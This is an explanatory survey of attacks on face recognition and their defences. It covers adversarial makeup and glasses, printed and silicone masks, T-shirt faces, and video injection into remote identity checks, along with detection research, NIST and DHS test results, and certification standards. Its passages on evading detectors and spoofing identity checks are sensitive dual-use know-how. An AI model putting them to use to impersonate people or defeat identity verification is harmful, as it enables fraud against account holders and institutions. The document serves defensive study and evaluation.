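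There is some evidence that these attacks can defeat both face recognition and PAD. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes computed, 3D-printed coverings for part of the face. The coverings allowed impersonation on two commercial recognition services, a phone and an automated access-control system, and often passed commercial anti-spoofing services as well. *Ghost Attack* (2026), which uses a reflection in glass, also reports defeating both defences at once.

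Evasion requires less, since a street camera may run no PAD, and at a gate a PAD alarm stops the traveller just as a failed match does. Several participants in Borsukiewicz and colleagues' study could not unlock their phones while wearing the computed paint. The researchers attribute this to a strict threshold, but the phones' PAD could also have been responsible.

### Locating, covering and removing the pattern

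A detector can look for a strong pattern in a small region. In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, Chen and Wei (2023) locate the region by its mismatch with its surroundings and the abnormal values it produces inside a recognition network, then fill it with plausible content. For objects in general, they report an average accuracy gain of 57% over no defence, compared with 37% for the best earlier defences. On a face, the filled-in area would contain invented features, which could mislead a matcher in a new way.

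*RADAP* (2023) avoids this by masking the region and comparing the rest of the face with a matcher trained to handle covered areas. This loses the information under the mask, which is considerable if the pattern surrounds the eyes.

Software can also check for a pattern without knowing what it looks like, by covering one region of the face at a time in both the probe and the reference and recalculating the similarity. In an invented example, an impersonator's similarity to the target falls from 0.45 to 0.08 when the software covers the spectacle frames, while a genuine user's falls from 0.70 to 0.58. The much larger fall shows that the impersonator's match depended almost entirely on one region. In an evasion attack, covering the pattern raises the similarity instead, say from 0.15 to 0.55. Testing 20 regions takes 20 more embeddings of each probe, and the method is less useful against paint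 or light spread over the whole face, because no single region accounts for the result. An attacker who knows about any of these checks can include it in the search for a pattern, as with digital perturbations.

At a staffed gate, an officer can ask the person to take off their glasses or hat, or put away their phone, and take another picture. This takes a few seconds and defeats every removable pattern, including unknown ones. An automated gate can give the same instruction if it can check that the person has complied. Makeup takes longer to remove, and some people have medical or religious reasons to keep a covering on. Brighter lamps at the gate should weaken a projected pattern, judging by the failures Nguyen and colleagues recorded. None of these measures works for a street camera, whose subjects don't know they are being compared with a watch-list.

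### Makeup that hides the face from the detector

Anti-surveillance makeup, also called computer vision dazzle or CV dazzle, targets face detection, which comes before recognition. The artist Adam Harvey designed makeup and hairstyles to stop software from finding a face, so that it never computes an embedding. He developed them by observing how the Viola–Jones detector, then the most widely used, behaved, rather than by calculating a pattern.

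That detector runs each part of a picture through a series of simple tests, many of them comparisons of light and dark areas, and discards the part as soon as it fails one. Bold blocks of colour and hair across the face disrupt the contrasts it tests for. Sharif and colleagues calculated the changes needed to hide the face from the detector in 20 photographs and succeeded in 19. Adding accessories such as a wig or a winter hat hid the face in all 20 and reduced the average change per pixel from 16.1 levels to 3.0. They did not try this on real faces.

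Dazzle makeup has become less effective against modern detectors, which are neural networks trained on varied and partly hidden faces. It also makes the wearer easy for a person to spot. Computed patterns usually leave the face detectable. Leonenkova and colleagues measured the camera's confidence that a face was present, and counted a high value as a strength of their attack. The system then records an unknown visitor rather than no visitor. Either outcome may be enough for a protester who wants to avoid identification, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity.

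## Photographs, screens and masks shown to the camera

In most presentation attacks, the attacker shows the camera a likeness of someone else rather than a computed pattern. The likeness can be a photograph, a video, a mask, a face made up to resemble that person, or a T-shirt printed with their face. The international standard's term for whatever the attacker presents is "presentation attack instrument". Pictures of most people are easy to find, so a face cannot work as a secret. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, therefore divides recognition into deciding whether the sample matches the stored reference and deciding whether it comes from a live person.

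A good likeness of the victim usually passes the face matcher. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, review earlier tests in which prints and screens matched the victim more than 90% of the time, with few exceptions, one of which was an algorithm that also rejected many genuine users. Matchers that tolerate changes in lighting and expression evidently also accept faces on prints and screens, so protection depends on presentation attack detection (PAD).

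### What each object leaves in the picture

A printed photograph reflects light differently from skin. Light scatters beneath the skin's surface, which softens small shadows, while paper reflects most of it from the top layer. The printer reproduces a limited range of colours with tiny dots of ink. The face is also photographed twice, once to make the print and again during the attack, and loses some fine detail each time. A print is flat, never blinks and has no pulse, and its edges or the attacker's fingers may be in view.

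A screen emits its own light and can show a video of the victim blinking and talking. Its glass may reflect the room, and its brightness may flicker. It also has a regular grid of pixels, which can interact with the camera's own grid to produce moiré, a pattern of broad stripes. Suppose that one screen pixel covers 1.05 camera pixels. The screen's grid then repeats 0.952 times per camera pixel, and the camera, which samples once per pixel, records the difference:

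|1/1.05 − 1| = 0.048 cycles per pixel

The stripes repeat every 21 pixels, although neither grid has a pattern that coarse. Blur can hide them, and so can shrinking the picture before analysis.

Masks have depth, unlike photographs and screens. A rigid mask has a nose and cheeks in roughly the right places, but it doesn't move when the wearer speaks and may leave visible gaps around the eyes. A flexible silicone mask follows some of the wearer's movements, but it tends to have an unnaturally even colour and to weaken the pulse signal from the skin underneath. A nylon mask is a photograph of the victim printed on stretchy cloth. It combines photographic detail with the shape of a real head, but the fabric distorts the print and reflects light differently from skin.

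A mask may be harder to match than a photograph. In the older tests that Ibsen and colleagues cite, most algorithms accepted more than 78% of attempts with three-dimensional masks. But in a later test of two commercial matchers with custom silicone masks of eight people, the highest acceptance rate was 28.2% at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. At an FMR of 0.01%, the matchers rejected the masks without PAD.

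An attacker wearing imitative makeup still has real skin, a pulse and a head of normal depth, and so passes a check for a living person. The remaining signs of an attack are the texture of the cosmetics, which many honest people also wear, and any mismatch between the painted shading and the actual shape of the face. For example, cosmetics can darken the side of a nose to make it look narrower without changing its shape. Ibsen and colleagues report that high-quality makeup has succeeded in impersonation.

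A face printed on a T-shirt is nearly as flat as paper, but it appears below a living person's head. A PAD program that receives only a tight crop around the printed face cannot use that clue.

### Judging pictures already taken

Passive PAD analyses an image or video without asking the user to do anything. Early programs measured texture with local binary patterns. Such a program compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for every neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for every darker one. If the central pixel's brightness is 120 and its neighbours' are 118, 125, 130, 119, 121, 117, 140 and 122, the code is 01101011, or 107 in decimal. Making the whole picture brighter leaves the code unchanged. The program counts how often each of the 256 codes occurs in the face, and a classifier learns which counts are typical of skin and which of paper or glass.

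Neural networks now learn such features themselves. Some also estimate depth from a single image. Developers train these networks to output a face-shaped depth map for a genuine face and a flat one for a print or a screen. The map isn't a measurement of depth, because a good photograph contains the same shadows as the face it shows. The network can only output a flat map if it detects dots, blur or reflections. It may give a mask a normal depth map, since a mask does have the shape of a face.

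Several frames can provide real evidence of depth. If a phone 30 centimetres from the nose and 40 from the ears moves 2 centimetres sideways, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels records the nose shifting by 67 pixels and the ears by 50. On a flat print held parallel to the camera, both shift by 67. Video can also reveal a pulse. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the pulse as absent from prints and replays. In principle, though, a good recording on a good screen could preserve some of it.

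### Challenges and extra sensors

Active PAD requires the user to respond to a request, for example by blinking or turning their head. The request has to be unpredictable. If a system chooses one of four movements at random three times, there are 4³ = 64 possible sequences, and a single prepared recording has a 1.6% chance of showing the right one. A photograph cannot pass. Someone wearing a mask or makeup can turn their own head, so the request adds little protection against those attacks unless the movement also reveals a stiff surface or an edge.

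Sensor-based PAD uses measurements that an ordinary camera does not record. Many screens emit little near-infrared light, so the face they display is dark or missing in an infrared picture. Inks and mask materials may also reflect infrared differently from skin. Depth cameras measure shape directly. A time-of-flight sensor sends out light and times its return:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

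A difference of one centimetre changes the time by about 67 trillionths of a second. Measuring depth easily separates a flat screen from a face, but a well-made mask has the right shape, so depth alone will not expose it. Manasa and colleagues note that cost and complexity limit the use of such sensors. A bank can't choose the hardware when customers use their own phones, and a passport office that receives a finished photograph has no depth measurements to check.

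### NIST's test of 2023

The largest public comparison of passive PAD software is more than three years old. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (2023), Ngan, Grother and Hom tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 bona fide presentations, nearly all still pictures. NIST kept the pictures secret from developers, although public sources describe every type of attack. The test excluded active PAD, special sensors and images that bypass the camera.

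NIST tested all 82 algorithms on detecting impersonation and 27 of them on detecting evasion as well. The table gives the lowest missed-attack rate (APCER) that any algorithm achieved with the false-alarm rate (BPCER) held at 1%. A dash means NIST did not use the attack in that task.

| Attack | Best result, impersonation | Best result, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
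| Photograph or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | – | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | – | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | – | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | – | 5.2% |

NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well, so the named attacks make passive PAD look more effective than the full list does.

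Type 4 was the hardest in both tasks. To catch 99% of these attacks, even the best algorithm had to reject about one genuine picture in five. NIST used the same 619 attacks in both tasks, so the pictures don't explain the gap between 13% and 62%. The algorithm that missed 13% when looking for impersonation missed 63% when looking for evasion. Developers had written separate functions for the two tasks, and Ngan and colleagues take the difference in results as evidence that each function targets particular attacks. Evasion may also be harder to define, since a detector has to tell a disguise from ordinary changes in appearance.

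The best results in the table come from different algorithms, so an operator who buys one algorithm cannot expect to get all of those results. The algorithm with the lowest miss rate for impersonation type 1 (7%) was not among the ten best for type 4, where the tenth-best algorithm missed 59% of attacks.

The strength of a zero result as evidence also depends on the number of attempts. If an algorithm misses none of n independent attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true missed-attack rate is about 3/n. That limit is 0.2% for the 1,417 photographs and screens. It is 1.4% for the 207 silicone-mask pictures, and probably higher, because pictures of the same masks are not independent. The report gives an uncertainty of ±0 for these results because it estimated uncertainty by resampling the scores, and every resample of a set with no errors also has no errors.

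### Zooming in, adding frames and combining scores

Most of the print and screen pictures showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. NIST tested the same attacks again with the view zoomed in to exclude both. Four algorithms had missed none of the original impersonation attacks. On the zoomed pictures, three of them missed 0.5%, 1.1% and 2.8%, and the fourth dropped out of the top ten, whose lowest-ranked algorithms missed 6%. The detectors had evidently relied partly on what surrounded the face.

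Zooming clearly increased the errors of most of the better algorithms, in one case from 8% to 31%. Ngan and colleagues write that it increased the errors of all the algorithms, but their evasion results include an exception, whose missed-attack rate fell from 47% to 30%.

Some algorithms detected impersonation attacks better from video than from still pictures. NIST had 79 videos of attacks and 538 genuine ones, each with a still from the same session. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one algorithm missed 12% of attacks on stills but 6% on video, and another missed 10% on stills but 4% on video. A third did worse on video, missing 4% of attacks compared with 1% on stills. With only 79 attacks, each of these changes amounts to a few videos. The published comparison also ranks algorithms by their video results, which favours those that happened to improve.

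The gain from video was sometimes larger when NIST instead held the missed-attack rate at 1%. One algorithm rejected 19% of genuine people on stills and 2% on video. Another rejected all of them on stills and 7% on video.

Combining algorithms helped more consistently. Ngan and colleagues added the scores that four of the more accurate algorithms gave each picture. The sum outperformed the best single algorithm for every type of impersonation attack and most types of evasion.

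The size of such a gain depends on whether the algorithms make the same mistakes. Let d be the distance between the average scores of attacks and genuine pictures, in standard deviations. If four equally good detectors have errors with a correlation of r, the distance for their sum is

d_sum = 2d / √(1 + 3r)

The best detector for type 1 missed 7% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives a d of about 3.8 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Combining four such detectors would lower the missed-attack rate to about 0.7% if r is 0.5, but only to 3.6% if r is 0.8. Networks trained on the same public collections are likely to share many errors, so adding more of them would help less than adding a detector that uses different evidence, such as infrared.

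### Commercial systems since 2024

The US Department of Homeland Security has run a series of tests for remote identity checks, in which people photograph themselves with a phone. Its 2024 demonstration covered 21 systems, 15 of them passive. According to ID R&D's *IDLive® Face*, a product page from one of the entrants, only four met the benchmark of missing at most 3% of attacks. The attacks used familiar objects. Another entrant, quoted in Biometric Update's *Facephi touts ‘exceptional results’ on RIVTD face liveness detection test*, listed them as prints, screens, video playback and paper masks.

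Two passive systems missed no attacks, but ID R&D reports that its system had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. The other failed the usability threshold on all three phones in the test, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*.

Lighting and the model of phone can greatly change the false-alarm rate, which is the share of genuine people a system rejects. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026), Howard, Plesh and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 volunteers, taken with three models of phone. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine people. The researchers called a system acceptable if it rejected less than 3% on every phone.

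Seven of the nine systems passed in office lighting when a staff member guided the volunteer. Only four passed when volunteers took their own pictures with an automatic app, and one passed in near darkness. One system rejected nobody in office light on any phone, but in low light it rejected 66% of people on the iPhone, 38% on the Google phone and 4% on the Samsung.

Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of lighting from differences between systems and phones. For a typical system with a false-alarm rate of 1.4% in office light, the rate would rise to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. These figures cover only genuine users.

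The next DHS test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, measured both errors. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports results for six active and 12 passive systems. Three active systems met the required missed-attack rate, but only one passive system did. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.

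Paravision's result supports its executive's claim to Biometric Update that passive systems are no longer the weaker option, but the results of the other 11 passive entries do not. Active systems also had drawbacks. One missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds per transaction. Another missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, above the limit of 5%. This was probably Identy.io's entry, since *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) says that no other system in the test had a perfect record against attacks. The test procedures also differed, as active systems dealt with people in front of the camera while passive ones analysed pictures collected earlier.

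Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, reports that DHS used tougher data in the second round of the test and plans to name the vendors in the third, which would let buyers compare products without relying on the winners' announcements.

### The 2026 university benchmark

LivDet-Face is a university-run competition that tests submissions on secret data. The Center for Identification Technology Research, Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte organised the 2026 edition, according to *Mitek’s passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* (Jadhav, 2026). Incode, which won the video category, reports that 11 teams submitted 19 algorithms for still images, 11 for video and one complete system. The submissions faced ten types of attack, including a new mask with skin-tone makeup.

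Incode's average classification error rate was 4.74%, and the next team's was 8.94%. This measure usually averages the missed-attack rate and the false-alarm rate, so 4.74% could mean that the system missed 9.5% of attacks and raised no false alarms, or that both rates were about 5%. The hardest attacks to detect were high-quality three-dimensional masks and skin-toned masks with hair.

Mitek took the first three places for still images but gives no error rates in its announcement. Rankings alone don't show whether the best system would be good enough for a bank or a border gate. The gap between the two leading video entries shows that results on unseen attacks still differ widely between developers, as they did in 2023.

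### What a certificate can establish

Vendors often advertise a perfect result from an accredited laboratory. iBeta's *260501 CMC ATI PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes a typical basic test. The laboratory made 900 attacks, 150 with each species of instrument, and the product accepted none. By the 3/n rule, the product's true missed-attack rate for any one species could still be about 2%.

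The most demanding level uses better instruments but may use fewer attempts. Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab* describes a test with 100 attacks from four species and 50 genuine transactions, again without an error. If the laboratory divided the attacks equally, each species had 25 attempts, and a system that misses 11% of attacks from one species would still have a 5% chance of catching all 25. Accepting all 50 genuine transactions doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%. Such a test can expose a weak product but can't rank two good ones, and it covers only the species the laboratory used.

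### Masks of printed nylon

Manasa and colleagues tested what happens when a new species of attack appears. They had 25 people wear 28 nylon masks, first over the face and then on the back of the head. They extracted 11,627 face pictures and 20,794 back-of-head pictures from short phone videos, and compared them with 3,760 genuine pictures of 100 people. Mannequins wore the masks in another 18,797 pictures.

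They tried five published detectors without training them on nylon. Each detector came in four versions, trained on different combinations of public collections. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each detector's equal error rate (D-EER) over its four versions.

| Detector | Mask on the face | Mask on the back of the head |
|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.95% ± 0.94 | 6.28% ± 2.96 |
| DGUA | 3.39% ± 2.77 | 4.43% ± 0.82 |
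| FLIP | 9.07% ± 2.31 | 5.89% ± 1.58 |
| LMFD | 12.57% ± 0.91 | 9.19% ± 1.29 |
| GACD | 17.41% ± 20.82 | 28.40% ± 32.13 |

The best result is surprisingly good for an unfamiliar attack, but an operator could not have known from the detectors' earlier results which of the five to choose. The last row is more worrying because the standard deviation is larger than the average, which means that the choice of training collections could determine whether a detector is usable. For example, three versions with an error of 7% and one with 48% would produce nearly the same average and spread as GACD had for masks on the face.

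A detector in this test might respond to other differences between the genuine selfies and the mask images as well as to nylon. The people in the selfies were all Asian and about half were women, whereas the masks showed people of several ethnicities and 26 of the 28 were of men. The researchers also used the phone's front camera for the selfies and its rear camera for masks on the back of the head.

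### Faces on T-shirts

Ibsen and colleagues used pictures of 100 T-shirts, each printed with a different synthetic face. At least two of eight people wore each shirt, and each wearer held eight poses, which produced 1,608 attacks. For comparison, 19 people without such shirts provided 152 genuine pictures.

Three face detection programs found the printed face in more than 99% of pictures. Unless the wearer covered their real face, the programs usually found that too, so a system would have to choose between the two. If the printed face was selected, two recognition systems matched it to the victim about 99% of the time. In that experiment, the attacker had the victim's reference picture, as someone holding the victim's identity document might. A different photograph of the victim would probably match less often.

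Ordinary PAD had trouble detecting the shirts. The best of five approaches combined several methods and had a D-EER of about 12.5%. Ibsen and colleagues say this is comparable to the error rates of the best current methods on attacks absent from their training data.

Their solution uses the position of the face instead of texture. One program draws a box around each face, and another draws a box around the whole person. The detector measures the vertical distance between the top of the person's box and the top of the lowest face box. Suppose a picture is 720 pixels high and the person's box starts 60 pixels from the top. A real face might start at 75 pixels, a difference of 2% of the picture's height. A face on the chest might start at 380 pixels, a difference of 44%.

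This simple check separated every attack from every genuine picture. It needs no examples of printed shirts because it relies only on a person's face being on their head. The test was easy in some respects, with one person at a time in front of a white wall, and the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the scores. The method also assumes that the camera shows the upper body. The check fails if an attacker holds the printed face in front of their own, because the printed face is then where a real one would be. For that reason, Ibsen and colleagues suggest combining it with conventional PAD.

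### Why new cameras and new objects cause errors

A PAD network learns whatever separates genuine faces from attacks in its training pictures. If the developers photographed genuine faces with one phone and masks with another, the network can tell them apart by recognising the phone. If every print shows a hand at its edge, the network can learn to find hands. Such shortcuts work on test pictures from the same collection but fail on pictures from other sources.

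A new camera and a new kind of attack cause different problems. Suppose genuine pictures have an average suspicion score of 0 and attacks an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 1% of genuine pictures and misses 4.7% of attacks. The table shows what happens if conditions change but the threshold stays at 2.33.

| Change | False alarms | Missed attacks |
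|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4.7% |
| New camera raises all scores by 1 | 9.2% | 0.4% |
| New camera lowers all scores by 1 | 0.04% | 25% |
| New object has an average score of 2 | 1% | 63% |

In the two camera examples, the detector separates the groups as well as before, so an operator can restore the old error rates by moving the threshold. This requires only genuine pictures from the new camera, which are easy to collect. A separate threshold for each phone might therefore have prevented some of the false alarms that Howard and colleagues recorded. The new object is a harder problem because its scores overlap with those of genuine faces, and no threshold can fully separate them. False alarms also stay at 1%, so the operator gets no warning.

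Real cameras can do both kinds of damage at once. If a phone smooths away the noise in a dark picture, it may also remove the texture that distinguishes skin from paper. Distance also reduces texture, because a face that spans 1,000 pixels at one metre spans only ten at 100 metres through the same lens. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) covers that range with two types of sensor.

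### Attempts to make detectors generalise

Collecting more varied data is the most direct remedy. It works best for differences in cameras and lighting, because developers can buy most popular phones, but it cannot cover attacks that have not been invented yet.

Several methods try to stop a network from relying on the source of a picture. In adversarial training for this purpose, a second classifier tries to tell from the network's features which collection a picture came from. The main network adjusts its features to minimise

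L = L_attack − λ · L_source

L_attack is the error in detecting attacks, L_source is the second classifier's error, and λ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, the total loss falls when the second classifier's error rises, so the network learns to discard features that reveal the camera or the room. It may also discard useful features if, for example, one collection contains only masks and another only prints, because the features that identify the collection then also identify the attack.

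Another approach simulates, during training, the move to an unfamiliar collection. At each step, the software trains the network on some of the collections, tests it on one it has left out, and adjusts it to reduce the error on that one. This prepares the network for the kinds of difference found between the available collections, but the difference between paper and nylon may not resemble them.

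Anomaly detectors are trained only on genuine faces and flag anything that differs too much from them. In principle, they need no knowledge of attacks, but a genuine face captured by an unfamiliar phone may also differ too much from the training pictures. Detecting new attack objects can therefore mean more false alarms on new cameras. Anomaly detectors can also miss imitative makeup, because most of what the camera records is a normal living face.

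Much of the recent work starts from foundation models, large networks already trained on huge collections of general images. Those images cover far more cameras, materials and lighting conditions than any PAD collection. FLIP, one of the five detectors in the nylon study, starts from such a model and uses language to guide what the network learns from pictures. Its error rates of 9.1% and 5.9% were neither the best nor the worst, so broad training did not by itself solve the problem.

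Researchers also disagree on how much of the large model to change. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares models by linear probing, which leaves the whole network fixed and trains only a linear classifier on its output. This preserves what the model has learned, but it can fail if the output contains too little information about fine texture. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) belongs to a line of work that makes small changes inside the network. Low-rank adaptation keeps a layer's original weights W and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

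W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about a million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they add only 16,384 new weights to train, about 1.6% of the number in W. This limits how far the model can adapt to the peculiarities of a small PAD dataset, while still letting it learn something about masks and screens.

The T-shirt study suggests instead checking facts about people that do not depend on the training data. A face is at the top of a body, its nose is closer to the camera than its ears, and a person can respond to an unpredictable request. Each check detects only some attacks, but a new printer or fabric does not make it obsolete.

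## Images fed in behind the camera

An injection attack replaces the camera's images with other images on their way to the recognition software. The operator of a border gate owns the camera and the cable behind it, but in a remote identity check, such as one for opening a bank account from home, the customer owns the camera. The bank therefore has to decide how much to trust a device it has never seen.

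### Trusting a stranger's phone

In a typical remote check, the applicant photographs an identity document and then records a selfie or a short video. Software compares the face with the portrait on the document and runs presentation attack detection (PAD). In *Injection attack*, Carta (2025) attributes the spread of these checks in Europe to anti-money-laundering rules and the revised EU regulation on electronic identification. Governments use the checks to issue digital identities, and banks, insurers and health services use them for new customers.

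The server receives only pixel values, which don't prove that a camera sensor captured the image. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a draft international standard, describes the usual case as involving "untrusted online users" with their own webcams or phones.

PAD mostly works by detecting traces of paper, screens or masks, and an injected video has none. Carta explains that good PAD now detects screens easily, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. A detector trained only on paper, screens and masks may rate a clean injected video as more genuine than a real selfie taken in poor light.

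According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), PAD still gives some protection because the attacker must both inject the video and make it convincing enough to pass, but it is not enough to stop every injection attack.

### Fake content and false sources

A defender has to find out whether the content is fake and whether it came from the camera. The answers can differ:

| | From the camera | Inserted after the camera |
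|---|---|---|
| Real recording of the person | Honest customer | Replay of an old or stolen recording |
| Fake face | Deepfake shown on a screen | Deepfake fed into the data stream |

An injected replay uses genuine footage of the account holder. If a deepfake detector classifies the video as genuine, the result is correct, but the bank still admits an impostor. By contrast, a deepfake shown to the camera on a screen is fake footage recorded by an unmodified phone with a working camera.

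The European specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), names two parts of an attack. The injection attack method is how the attacker replaces the camera's data, and the injection attack instrument is the image or video that replaces it. Carta, who edited the specification, divides instruments into unaltered stolen recordings, altered ones such as face swaps and morphs, and wholly synthetic faces.

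Suppose attackers inject 1,000 videos, of which 700 are deepfakes and 300 are replays. The best video detector was estimated earlier to miss 47% of deepfakes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A content detector with that miss rate lets through 329 deepfakes and all 300 replays. A source check that misses 10% of injections, whatever they show, lets through 100 videos. If the two checks make independent mistakes, about 63 videos pass both. The real figure would probably be higher, because someone skilled enough to defeat the source check is also likely to have better fakes. Using both checks also gives honest customers two chances of a false alarm.

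### Checks on the device and the app

Software on the phone can look for signs that something other than the camera is supplying the pictures. NIST requires identity services to use such technical controls, and gives as examples detecting virtual cameras, emulated devices and jailbroken phones, whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions. A virtual camera is a program that other programs treat as a camera. Many people use one for innocent reasons, such as changing the background in a video call, so its presence alone doesn't prove fraud.

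These checks run on equipment that the attacker may control. Someone who can alter the app may also be able to alter what it reports, and scrambling the app's code only makes that slower. Device attestation addresses this with a key that the manufacturer locks into the phone's hardware. The server sends a random number n, and the phone replies with

A = Sign_K(n, m)

Here K is the locked key and m is a summary of the phone's software. The server verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares m with approved versions. Because n is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse an old reply.

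Attestation assumes that the key has not leaked, that m covers every program that could interfere, and that the approved software has no exploitable flaw. Even a correct reply describes the phone and does not show where a particular picture came from. Daon's *What the Media Gets Wrong About Deepfakes and iPhone Injection Attacks*, a vendor article, warns that injection can also succeed on phones that are not jailbroken. A strict policy also turns away honest customers with old or modified phones, and an ordinary webcam may have no locked key. NIST therefore requires some control on the source but only recommends attestation or authentication of the sensor.

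### Signing pictures at the camera

Signed capture ties the signature to the picture itself. Secure hardware in or next to the camera computes a hash H of the picture and signs it together with the server's random number:

s = Sign_K(H(picture), n)

If someone replaces the picture after the camera signs it, its hash no longer matches and the signature check fails, as with an altered portrait on a passport chip. The random number stops an attacker from reusing a picture that the same camera signed earlier.

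Phones sharpen and compress pictures, and either operation changes the hash, so the hardware must sign the picture after the last such step. The attacker must have no access to any step before signing. If all cameras of one model share a key, stealing it once compromises them all. Separate keys let an operator block one camera at a time.

A camera that signs its images will also sign a picture of a screen. The attacker then has to make a presentation attack, which puts the traces that PAD looks for back in the image. Signed capture therefore still needs PAD, but it removes the main advantage of injection.

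Few consumer cameras offer this protection. In July 2026, experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* said attestation in camera firmware was technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. They expected market demand, rather than regulation, to drive its adoption.

NIST requires encryption between the app and the server, which stops outsiders from changing a video as it crosses the network. A false video that entered the phone earlier is encrypted and sent to the server like a genuine one, so encryption does not prevent injection, though it is sometimes mistaken for a defense against it.

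Signatures are easier to introduce for identity documents than for faces. Kimery (2026), in *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing*, reports that Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, added mobile driver's licences in September 2026 while expanding its cryptographic and device-based defences. They carry data signed by the issuing authority, so a convincing picture of a licence is no longer enough, but the service still has to establish who is holding the phone.

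### Changing light and other surprises

Active PAD can use changing light instead of asking for random movements. The phone's screen flashes a random series of colours, and software checks that the light reflected from the face changes in the same order. With four colours and six flashes there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible series, so a prepared video has a 0.024% chance of showing the right one.

The reflection also depends on distance. A nose 30 centimetres from the screen receives about (40/30)² = 1.8 times as much of its light as ears 40 centimetres away, if the angle of the light is ignored. A uniform tint over the face would therefore look wrong.

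Daylight weakens the signal. If the screen adds 20 units of light to a face that already receives 100 from the room, the face brightens by 20%. Outdoors, where daylight supplies 10,000 units, it brightens by only 0.2%, or about a quarter of one level for a pixel at 128 on the 0 to 255 scale. Averaging over many pixels and frames recovers some of the signal, but a system that requires a clear response will reject customers standing in the sun.

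The calculation with 4,096 series covers only recordings made in advance. A program that generates the face live can respond to each colour as it appears, so the number of possible series hardly matters. Detection then depends on the quality of the relighting and the delay it causes. At 30 frames per second, a real reflection should appear within one or two frames, or up to 67 milliseconds. But a slow phone can also cause a delay, and the attacker may control the phone that measures it.

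When an employee watches an applicant by video, NIST requires random prompts, such as asking the person to move or to pass an object in front of their face, and training in signs of manipulation, including lag, poor synchronisation and uneven skin tone. The object test is weaker than it used to be, because face-swap software has been able to restore hands and glasses in front of a face since *FaceShifter* in 2019. Widely used video platforms also let a virtual camera replace a real one without notifying the participants, according to the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*.

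### Signs in the video stream

Mitek advertises checks on a video's origin that look for duplicated frames, unusual resolutions, and differences between what the phone captured and what the server received. Duplicated frames are suspicious because a real sensor's noise changes from frame to frame, even when the scene doesn't. But a poor connection can also cause software to repeat a frame.

The phone's motion sensors could provide another check. If a hand-held phone turns by one degree, distant objects should shift by about 17 pixels in the video from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A recording made elsewhere would not match the phone's movements. The check relies on genuine sensor readings, which are doubtful on a phone that has already supplied a false video.

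Stream checks catch careless attackers and known methods. They are also easy to update on the server, where an attacker cannot inspect them directly. But they rely on side effects of injection, which a new method may not have.

NIST also requires services to analyse the content of all submitted media for signs of forgery. They must test their detection software on both forged and genuine material, and record which kinds of forgery they tried and what share the software missed. Organisations that rely on a service can ask to see its results.

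### Three sets of rules

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved CEN/TS 18099 in October 2024 and published it that November. It covers attacks that take place after the picture is captured and before the embedding is computed. Laboratories first try to find an attack that works and then try to repeat it. They rate the attack by factors such as the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product it required. Carta describes three levels of evaluation (basic, substantial and high), which differ in the number of attacks and days of testing.

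This is more like searching for a way to break in than measuring error rates, which suits the threat. A mask has to be made and worn each time, so an attacker facing a PAD system that misses 2% of attacks still needs many attempts. Software can repeat an injection method that works, so one success in a laboratory may matter more than many failures.

The specification excludes testing of cryptographic mechanisms, such as secure hardware for storing keys, so a product can pass without anyone checking how well its attestation or signing keys are protected.

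CEN/TS 18099 is still provisional. It is initially valid for three years, with a consultation after two on whether to turn it into a full European Standard. The Slovak edition invited comments until November 2026. Sweden approved its own edition, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), in February and lists it as valid. A separate European standard for remote identity checks, ETSI 119 461, already requires injection testing, according to Biometric Update's July article.

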